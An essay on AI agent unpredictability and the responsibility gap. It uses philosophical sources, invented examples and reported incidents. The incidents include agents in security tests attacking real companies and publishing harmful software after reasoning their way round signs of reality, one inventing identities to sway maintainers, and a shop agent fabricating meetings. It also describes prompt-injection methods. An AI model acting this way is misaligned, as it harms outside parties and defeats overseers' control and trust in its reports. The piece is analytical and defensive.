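# Unpredictability of AI Agents from Environments, Tools, Users and Other Agents

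## The responsibility gap and the claim about whole systems

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using a machine-learning model to choose each step and software tools to carry it out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and pay invoices, but it is often hard to predict what an agent will do in a given week. This matters to philosophers and lawyers as much as to engineers, because people ordinarily blame one another only for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. When an agent causes harm that nobody foresaw, it may seem that nobody can fairly answer for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for the harm but nobody had the control and knowledge that blame usually requires.

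Modern AI runs on neural networks, large arrays of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. One explanation for the responsibility gap is that even the makers of these networks struggle to say why one produces a particular output. Another is that an agent acts on material from its surroundings, such as mail, web pages and the output of other programs. Its makers did not write most of this material, so even a perfectly understood agent might do things that nobody expected. Both explanations lead to the same conclusion about blame, but progress in understanding neural networks could undermine only the first.

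### Control, knowledge and learning machines

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its classic statement in *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts surrounding it and could freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) traces these conditions of control and knowledge to Aristotle. It treats the lack of either as an excuse for competent adults, who can otherwise be blamed, unlike infants and animals.

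Matthias then asked how the conditions apply to ordinary machines. In his view, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies how the machine will behave in normal use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because exploding is not part of a candle's normal use. Occasionally neither is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm while radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. The technician has done nothing wrong, and society bears the loss.

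A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer built a sound learning procedure, perhaps one that provably settles on the shortest overall waiting time, but could not predict what the lifts would do that day. Neither had the knowledge or control that blame requires. So society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

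Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce the argument to two premises: learning systems are very difficult, and sometimes impossible, for people to predict and control, and a person can be morally responsible for what a system does only if people can sufficiently predict and control it. They also make explicit that ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for it, so a manufacturer who could have found out but did not bother has no excuse. Some philosophers deny the gap, either because they see no wrongdoing in such cases or because they trace responsibility to whoever chose to use the machine.

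In Matthias's cases, the gap is that nobody is responsible for the harm. This differs from cases where someone is to blame but cannot be found. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter that rejects the gap, gives the example of chewing gum on a pavement, dropped by a person who has long since gone. A gap also differs from cases where several people are responsible and it is hard to divide the responsibility among them. One example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Open doors, an unstable ship and missing lights all contributed.

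### Where opacity comes in

Opacity bears on the premise about prediction. Matthias described the history of programming as a gradual loss of control. A programmer working in a language such as C writes every statement herself and can explain each one, and she is responsible for every error because she can always find and fix it. An expert system stores explicit rules, for example about motor faults. The order in which it runs is less obvious, but anyone can open it and correct a rule. A neural network contains no list of rules. Testers can give it examples and check the outputs, but they cannot inspect the information inside it or see what is missing.

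The opacity premise is the claim that people cannot foresee what a neural network will do because they cannot understand its internal workings. Lang and colleagues describe a Google breast-cancer screening system that learned from 91,000 mammograms. Its makers could compare its error rates with those of radiologists, but did not know why it labelled a particular image cancerous. In liability cases, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), opacity is likely to remain one of the most critical obstacles for victims who have to prove what caused their injury.

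If the gap rests on opacity, it may not last. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. If it succeeded completely, an engineer could read a neural network as a C programmer reads code. She could then find and fix its errors, and by Matthias's standard she would be responsible for the ones she left in. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) attributes a similar hope to Robbins, who argues that explainable systems keep humans in meaningful control and let others trace responsibility to designers and users. The paper doubts this, partly because a machine's explanations can lead laypeople to shift blame from its makers to the machine. That objection concerns how people assign blame and leaves open whether the makers could have foreseen the harm.

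Matthias's 2004 argument rested on more than opacity. He also held that as the creator's influence over a machine shrinks, the influence of its operating environment grows, and that nobody can predict what a great number of users and situations will do to it. With his lifts, for example, an engineer who could read every weight in the controller would still not know that a conference will fill floor 34 next week and change how the lifts behave.

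### The argument without the opacity premise

Unlike those lifts, today's agents usually contain a neural network that stays fixed while they work, and everything around it changes, which makes the argument clearer. The model is the trained neural network alone, which turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and runs it in a loop. The agent is the model and scaffold together, pursuing a goal over many steps and acting through tools. The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on and receives information from, such as mailboxes, websites, customers and other agents.

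Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, make the same distinction between agent and model, using coding assistants as their example. Early chatbots offered suggestions for code the user pasted in, while an assistant such as Claude Code moves through a whole codebase, searches outside documentation, edits files, runs the result and adapts to what happens. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, matters for responsibility because the model's output has no effect until that code acts on it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that however inappropriate the model's response, this code determines whether and how to carry it out.

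In each turn of the loop, the scaffold assembles a text x from its instructions, its memory and the latest information from the environment. The model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible continuation y. The scaffold samples one y and runs any tool call it contains. The environment responds, and the response becomes part of the next x. Complete interpretability of the model would give us p and an explanation of p, but not the x that the model will receive.

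The argument about whole systems is that an agent's conduct depends both on its model and on a long series of inputs that its makers do not write and nobody knows in advance. A person who understood the model completely could therefore still fail to foresee what the agent would do, and if blame requires foresight, the responsibility gap remains. System-level unpredictability is an inability to foresee what an agent does in its environment that comes from the interaction between the two, not from ignorance of the model. Engineers meet a version of this problem when they check components one at a time because, as *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points out, properties that hold for single components may not hold when the components interact.

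Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the claim into a theorem. In their model an environment includes a hidden state that affects outcomes, and each agent has its own observations and a probabilistic rule for choosing actions. They then ask for a way of assigning responsibility with four properties:

- nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally;
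- nobody bears more than she could have predicted;
- at least one party bears a real share for every type of outcome;
- the shares always add up to the whole.

Above a certain level of machine autonomy, and where humans and machines influence one another in a loop, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual agents can have all four properties, according to a formal proof. More transparency at the same level of autonomy does not help. The proof holds inside its model, and the 3,000 test cases were synthetic, so they check the derivation but give little evidence about real deployments. The result also depends heavily on the requirement that the shares of responsibility always add up to the whole. The case of the technician who lost the Mars vehicle is a reason to reject that requirement, because some accidents are nobody's fault.

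### Four reasons why behaviour is hard to predict

"Unpredictable" covers four different conditions, and interpretability does not treat them all.

The opacity premise is that observers do not understand how the model works. For example, an observer who sees a model approve one invoice and refuse a nearly identical one cannot explain why, and so cannot predict what it will do with the next. Complete interpretability would remove this ignorance.

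Even with full knowledge of the model, chance in sampling would remain. The scaffold usually draws each continuation at random according to p, so two runs from an identical start can diverge at an early word and end very differently. Engineers can reduce this randomness by always taking the most probable continuation. Knowing the odds is still useful, because they can show that a harmful step is likely over a long run even when nobody can predict which step it will be. Suppose that an agent takes a harmful step once in 1,000 steps, independently each time. The chance of at least one such step in a run of 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and over 10,000 steps it exceeds 99.99 per cent.

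Uncertainty about future inputs has little to do with the model. A complete account of a model would give the probability of each output for any given text, but it would not predict which text will arrive. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) identifies the unpredictable environment as the main reliability challenge for agents in operation, and adds that testing before deployment covers only a limited snapshot of real situations. Interpretability could show which inputs would be dangerous, so that a developer could block them, but not whether any of them will arrive.

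Even someone who knew the model, the random draws and the inputs may also have no quicker way to learn the outcome than running the system. A well-known arithmetic puzzle has two rules: halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add one. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1, and no known formula gives that count without working through the steps. An agent's loop can behave in the same way, because each action changes what comes next. Interpretability might help if it uncovered a summary, such as a plan already present in the model's computations, that let an observer predict the outcome early, but such a summary may not exist. Developers can run a copy of the agent beforehand, but the copy needs the environment's replies, which are also future inputs.

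### A payment program with five rules

An invented case isolates one of these reasons. A company pays its suppliers with a small program that contains no neural network at all. Its rules are:

1. On the due date of each approved invoice, pay the supplier's account on file.
2. Read messages only from suppliers on the company's list.
3. Check the digital signature on each message against the key registered for that supplier, and discard the message if the check fails.
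4. If a validly signed message asks for new bank details, replace the details on file.
5. Record every change and every payment.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. If a thief takes over a supplier's account, including the key, and sends a signed request to change the bank details, the signature passes the check. The program then replaces the details and pays the next invoice to the thief.

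Anyone can read the program in a minute, it makes no random choices, and working out what it will do with a given message takes no longer than reading its rules. Its author lacked only the knowledge that it would receive a signed message from someone other than the supplier. A system can therefore be unpredictable without a neural network or learning, and no advance in interpretability would have stopped the payment. To that extent, the argument about whole systems is right.

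Its conclusion about blame does not follow so easily. The thief is responsible for the theft, and if the police never find him, he is in the same position as whoever dropped the chewing gum. It remains open whether the program's author, or the company that ran it, can argue that the loss was unforeseeable. Porter distinguishes harms that people did not foresee from harms that are unforeseeable. She also distinguishes a system's output from the harm that follows. In the payment program, the output was exactly what rule 4 prescribes, and only the harm was unexpected.

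A reader could have foreseen this kind of harm by comparing Rules 3 and 4. Rule 3 establishes that a message came from someone who holds the key. Under Rule 4, that message counts as the supplier's own wish. If someone else gets hold of the key, the money therefore goes to the wrong person. The reader could not have predicted from the rules which supplier would be affected, on which day or for what sum.

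The author could have foreseen this kind of harm, in which money is sent to a thief who controls a supplier's account, but only the thief could have foreseen the particular event, this payment in this way on this day. Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough to take precautions against it. Without knowing the date of the theft, the company could telephone the supplier on a number already on file before changing any details, or hold the first payment to a new account for a few days. Courts rely on a similar distinction when they ask whether a harm was foreseeable.

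The distinction exposes a weak step in the 2004 argument. Matthias concluded that the lift manufacturer could not justly answer for the "specific behaviour of the machine", which is a claim about an event. But he also held that any system that learns by trial and error will make errors, so the manufacturer does know that errors of some kind will come. In a footnote, he dismissed statistical knowledge as no help in deciding responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee against error. But blame seldom requires certainty that harm will occur. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit is responsible if someone falls, even though he could not say who would fall or when. Porter counts harms within a known and accepted error rate as foreseen, even if nobody wanted them, and this seems the better view.

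This reply depends on how broadly the kind of harm is described. Any payment failure is foreseeable if it is described only as "something goes wrong with a payment", but not if the description has to include the date and the sum. Porter runs into this problem when she looks for a case in which the output was unforeseen but the harm was foreseen. She finds one hard to imagine unless "foreseen" covers all future harms of a general type. A reasonable test is whether the description suggests a precaution. "A thief takes over a supplier's account" suggests a telephone call to the supplier, while "something goes wrong" doesn't suggest any precaution.

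By that test, the argument about whole systems excuses people only if a careful person would not have listed even the kind of harm that occurred. For five rules, the list is short enough to write in an afternoon. It is much longer for an agent with a browser, a mailbox and authority to pay, and Porter expects complex systems to cause more varied harms than their makers allowed for when they decided how much risk to accept. In one of her invented cases, a robot that helps care-home residents stand up pulls too hard and wrenches a man's shoulders and wrists, because he expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. A careful person would not have listed the lawnmower, but excessive force is an obvious hazard for a machine that lifts frail people.

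## Open-ended environments

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a windblown beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because it climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops beside another ant. The ant has only a general sense of where home is, and it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that the complexity of the path is really that of the beach, and that another small creature with the same home might well follow a similar path.

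He then imagined a machine the size of an ant, with similar senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it cannot climb. If its path resembled the ant's, the workings of the ant's cells would matter little to where the ant walks. Like the payment program with five rules, such a machine would be easy to understand completely but could still end up somewhere its maker did not expect.

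Simon extended the idea to human thinking. The computer scientist Weizenbaum (1975) cited it as an explicit case of science distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. A similar caution applies to AI agents. The machine ant is simple because Simon stipulated that it was, but training gives a large neural network many dispositions that nobody specified. Two networks may therefore behave very differently in the same environment.

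A complicated path can still be predictable. Someone who knew the ant's rules and had a map of every dune and pebble could predict its path. An AI agent's developers have no such map of its environment, and parts of that environment, unlike the beach, change in response to what the agent does. For example, a customer who gets a discount may ask for a bigger one.

### Known rules and unknown answers

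The loop between agent and environment makes this exact. Write o₀ for the task the agent starts with, a₁ for its first action, o₁ for the environment's answer, and so on. After t steps the history is hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). The agent's rule gives the probability π(a | h) of each possible next action after a history h. This rule combines the scaffold's way of assembling the text with the model's probabilities for continuing it. The environment has a probability e(o | h, a) of giving each possible answer. The probability of a whole history is the product, over all its steps, of

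π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × e(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ).

Complete knowledge of the agent supplies every π and no e.

Making the agent deterministic does not make its behavior much easier to predict. Even if it always takes the same action after a given history, the task fixes only its first action. The second depends on the environment's first response, and the third depends on the first two. Someone who knows the agent's rule can therefore work out its path for any sequence of responses, but cannot predict which path it will take without knowing the responses in advance.

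The number of possible histories grows quickly as an agent takes more steps. If the environment can respond in ten distinguishable ways at each step, there are 10^20 possible histories after twenty steps, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. Real environments return web pages and emails, which can take far more than ten forms.

This count can be misleading. A thermostat that reads one of ten temperatures every minute also has 10^20 possible histories after twenty minutes, but it is easy to understand because it can only switch the heating on or off. Some facts also hold on every path, so if the payment program refused any sum above £500, a reader could establish that from the code without tracing any history. The tree is too large for anyone to predict the particular event, but predicting the kind of harm depends more on which actions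 the agent can take and whether ordinary software limits them.

Some histories are more likely than others. If the most common answer comes back nine times in ten at each step, the history made up entirely of those answers accounts for about 12 per cent of twenty-step runs. A developer who tests only that history has not tested what happens in the other 88 per cent.

Safety engineers have long dealt with open-ended environments by narrowing them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it applies to frail people, while for the same robot in a factory, the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its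 autonomy before they start work.

Some standards allow engineers to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor. A car may have one motor for each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and the analyst has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. A deployer can narrow the agent's environment by letting it read only certain messages or pay only certain accounts. But people often want an agent because it can handle requests that nobody listed beforehand. If the deployer narrows the environment too far, the agent loses that ability and becomes much like the payment program.

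### Mistakes over many steps

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which is about 82 per cent for 20 steps, 37 per cent for 100 steps and less than 1 per cent for 500 steps. To complete 100 steps nine times in ten, it would need to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right. Such an agent can therefore look dependable in a short demonstration but fail at most long tasks.

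One objection to this calculation is that agents notice and repair mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and correct the fault, so one wrong step need not ruin the task. Suppose again that the agent goes wrong at one step in 100, but that once off course it has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each step. In the long run it is on course for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time. Its chance of being on course at the hundredth step is also about 95 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the earlier calculation. Doubling the repair rate raises the long-run share as much as halving the error rate.

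The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose two agents each get 99 per cent of their steps right on a 100-step task. If the first gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the others, it completes 99 per cent of its runs. If the second makes exactly one mistake in every run, it never completes a run without a mistake. The success rate per step therefore predicts little about long tasks unless the distribution of mistakes is known, and measuring that distribution requires running the whole task many times.

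An agent can fix some mistakes, such as a faulty program, but it cannot recover a payment that a thief has already withdrawn. It also needs evidence to notice a mistake, and it may misread that evidence because of its earlier actions.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent in an environment where people could ask it for anything. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit without letting the balance fall below zero. It could search the web, set prices, talk to customers through the office chat system, email wholesalers and ask Andon Labs employees to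 restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesalers, without the agent's knowledge.

The agent also kept notes, because the full history h of the shop was longer than the text the model could process at once. Its later behavior therefore depended on what it had written down. Simon similarly treated human memory as part of the environment to which a thinking person adapts. On that view, a false note can mislead an agent just as a false email can.

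The shop lost money. An employee light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a run of orders for metal objects. The agent quoted prices without checking costs and sold some cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it directed customers to a payment account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99 per cent of the customers. The agent announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

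In another episode the agent did recover. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling employees this story, it went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. The recovery involved a second fabrication, so it is less reassuring than the coding agent's.

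Nobody could have listed the tungsten cubes or the blazer in advance, but anyone who leaves an inexperienced assistant in charge of a shop expects customers to bargain. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it far too willing to agree to requests. If so, the losses came from the model's tendency to agree, which an office full of people who enjoyed testing it brought out.

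Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful shop, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The company had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. A second agent acting as the shop's chief executive cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the company doubts that it helped.

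These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the environment, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. New kinds of requests still caused trouble. One engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

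Anthropic came closest to changing only the agent's surroundings when it handed the shop over to journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*. One of them wrote, in an account carried by To Vima, that the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 in three weeks and that both the shopkeeper and its chief executive accepted a fake board resolution. The experiment was not controlled, since the journalists set out to break the system and tried the set-ups from both phases, but it is still good evidence that an agent's record with one group of people poorly predicts its record with another.

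The case is weaker evidence that the losses were unforeseeable, because the first phase had already shown that customers could talk the agent into giving things away. That description of the harm is specific enough to suggest a precaution. Checkout software that refuses any price below cost would have prevented most of the giveaways, however inventive the customers were, but it would not have stopped the agent from buying a live fish.

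### Test environments with an open door

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing agents in a closed environment first. But in 2026, several companies found that environments they had thought were closed were connected to the internet. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran these environments for cybersecurity exercises called capture the flag, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

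Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's instructions had said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had noticed, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026 that the first search had missed and that the company found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

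On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had reached the internet through a misconfiguration by Irregular and exploited a weakness in another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had accessed systems at three real companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular blamed human error: the name of the test's fictional company matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had unintended internet access. The disclosures came weeks apart, but Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular regards them as one issue and told the AI companies about it in late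 July. OpenAI was one of those companies, but its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face was a separate incident in which they broke out of their test environment through a software flaw.

Safety engineers would call this a common cause failure, in which one underlying fault produces several failures that look separate. Models from several companies misbehaved in environments from the same supplier, which suggests that the environments were a cause, though the models may also have been at fault.

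### What the models contributed

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The models had been instructed to attack and told they were in a simulation, but they had no list of permitted targets. Such exercises normally use realistic settings, so a model could mistake a real company for part of the simulation.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in its reasoning, it noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet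 was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model broke into one company's system, later concluded that the system was real and stopped.

In September Anthropic withdrew part of its July account. The company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their situation, and it now found two faults in the models themselves, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on and a readiness to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Its main method was still to read the models' actions and written reasoning, but it also ran replays, in which engineers edited the text a model saw and restarted it from a chosen point in a recorded run. Anthropic is less certain about the replays because small details of the setup can change the results.

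In one experiment, engineers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies labelled 79 per cent of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The copies had the same weights and saw the same evidence, but they lacked the model's history from the incident. That history can change how an agent interprets evidence because the agent loop includes its earlier words and actions in the input to its next step.

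Inserting signs that the environment was real, just before the model committed to publishing the software, raised the share of replays in which it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. Only an explicit line stating that the computer was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from publishing. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

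The engineers also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays. With one turn of the model's own activity in between, it stopped in 55 per cent, and with three turns in 40 per cent. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and observed the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. This pattern is evidence against both simple models of accumulating error, because the chance of repair fell as the agent continued on the wrong course instead of staying constant.

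The company produced these results itself and relied on other AI models to classify most of the outputs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

Replays also show how little can be inferred from a single good outcome. When the engineers replayed the internal research model's run, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases, and Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that the company saw no need for public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had worked. But a model that stops only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. The accounts also differ on when Gemini stopped. Qazinform reports that it stopped before completing the action, while Xinhua reports that it stopped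 further activity after it had already gained access.

Agents can also go beyond their task when their internet access is intentional. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet on during its own cybersecurity exercise. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the volunteers who maintain real software projects. The attempts failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

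Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so their lower rate is hard to interpret.

The incidents depended on both the model and the environment, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the cause. Anthropic believes that the same models would have caused none of the incidents if the environments had been sealed as intended. Even with the internet connection open, a model that stopped at the first strong sign of a real target would have done far less damage. Anthropic also thinks the models would likely never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In the fourth incident,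 which the company has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Simon's machine looks for another way round when blocked, and a rule like this describes several of these runs fairly well. In a sealed environment, an agent following the rule either fails the exercise or finds an ingenious solution. If the environment is accidentally connected to the outside, the rule can lead the agent to a real company. Nobody could have predicted from the rule which company that would be. But a careful person could have listed "the agent attacks a real system" as a kind of harm, because the developers had already seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and had given these models the task of breaking into computers. The precautions follow from that description: sealing the network, checking the seal, naming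 the permitted targets, and choosing a fictional name that nobody owns.

Anthropic says its testing before release had not anticipated the incidents because it had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted systems. Testers in open-ended environments cannot try every such combination. The internet connection was a different kind of unknown, because testers can check whether a machine can reach the internet but cannot look up what a customer will ask for next week. A person familiar with the Meta case told Gold that some test environments allow limited internet access on purpose, to imitate real threats. In those environments, testers need to establish exactly which outside systems the machine can reach.

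## Tools, outside text and users' settings

An agent affects its environment only through tools, and it learns about that environment mostly through them too. A tool is ordinary software that the scaffold lets the model use, such as a web search, a mail program or a payment service. Nobody can predict everything that customers and strangers will send to an agent, but the choice of tools determines which unexpected messages can do damage. The deployer makes that choice at first, and users often add tools, instructions and permissions of their own later.

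### How an agent uses a tool

A hypothetical mail assistant illustrates where tools fit into the agent's loop. It can search its user's mailbox, read messages and send them. The user asks whether the plumber has replied.

1. The scaffold joins several pieces of text into one: the deployer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from earlier sessions and the user's question.
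2. The model continues this text. Its developer trained it on examples of tool use, so the continuation is a short request in a fixed format, with the name of the search tool and the word "plumber".
3. The scaffold recognises the format and runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result, including the plumber's message, to the end of the earlier text and gives the whole of it to the model again.
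5. The model continues the longer text, either with another tool request or with an answer for the user.

At step 4, a stranger's words join the same text as the deployer's instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as eventually "glued together" into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Scaffolds label the parts, and developers train models to give the deployer's and the user's words priority over anything in a tool's result. But the labels are part of the text too, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them.

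A stranger who writes part of the model's input can choose wording that serves their own purposes. If one message in ten million would make the assistant forward a password, ordinary mail will almost never include that message, but an attacker can try variants until one works. An agent's record with ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to what it will do under attack.

### Harmless tools, harmful together

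The mail assistant can read its user's private mail, read mail from strangers and send mail. Each ability is useful and looks safe on its own. Reading private mail, for example, harms nobody if the contents stay where they are. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world the "lethal trifecta". In his example, an attacker emails the assistant, claims that its user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address, and asks it to delete the originals afterwards. Whoever receives those emails can take over the user's accounts.

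This theft requires all three abilities. An assistant that reads only the user's own notes never sees the thief's request. One that reads strangers' mail but no private mail has nothing worth stealing, and one that can't send anything can't give the thief the passwords. A tester who examined each tool separately would pass all three, because the danger comes only from combining them.

If users can switch twenty tools on or off, they can assemble more than a million sets, and no developer will test them all. Willison's rule makes such testing unnecessary for this kind of theft. Someone can answer three yes-or-no questions about each tool, sixty in all, and then check whether any set in use has at least one "yes" to each question. The theft is foreseeable, even though nobody can predict which message will cause it.

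A tool that only fetches web pages can also send data out, because an attacker can get the agent to put stolen text in the address of the page it requests. A picture that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks can send data out in the same way. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had all three abilities by itself. It could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

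These connectors often use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models, which encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. According to Willison, suppliers have promptly blocked most of the attacks that researchers found against the suppliers' own products, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Suppliers cannot do this for combinations that users put together themselves.

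### Prompt injection

Attacks like this are a form of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Willison coined the term in 2022, borrowing from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in the language SQL. If a program copies a visitor's input into a command without checking it, the visitor can type a command of his own, and the database will run it.

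David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why comparing the two attacks can mislead. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him. The model may do so.

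The candidate's attack is indirect, since he never uses the recruiter's system himself. In a direct attack, the person typing to the agent tries to talk it out of its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. The distinction matters for blame because the user in an indirect attack may have done nothing unusual. He may have only asked for a summary of his mail, when a stranger had written part of the text that determined what the agent did.

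### How often the attacks work

Much of the evidence comes from public contests in which people compete for prizes by getting agents to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and about 3.4 per cent of the attempts (more than 62,000) succeeded. Attackers succeeded repeatedly against every model, and together they achieved every forbidden result on the organisers' list. In one scenario they got a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though its instructions included the user's age, which was 14.

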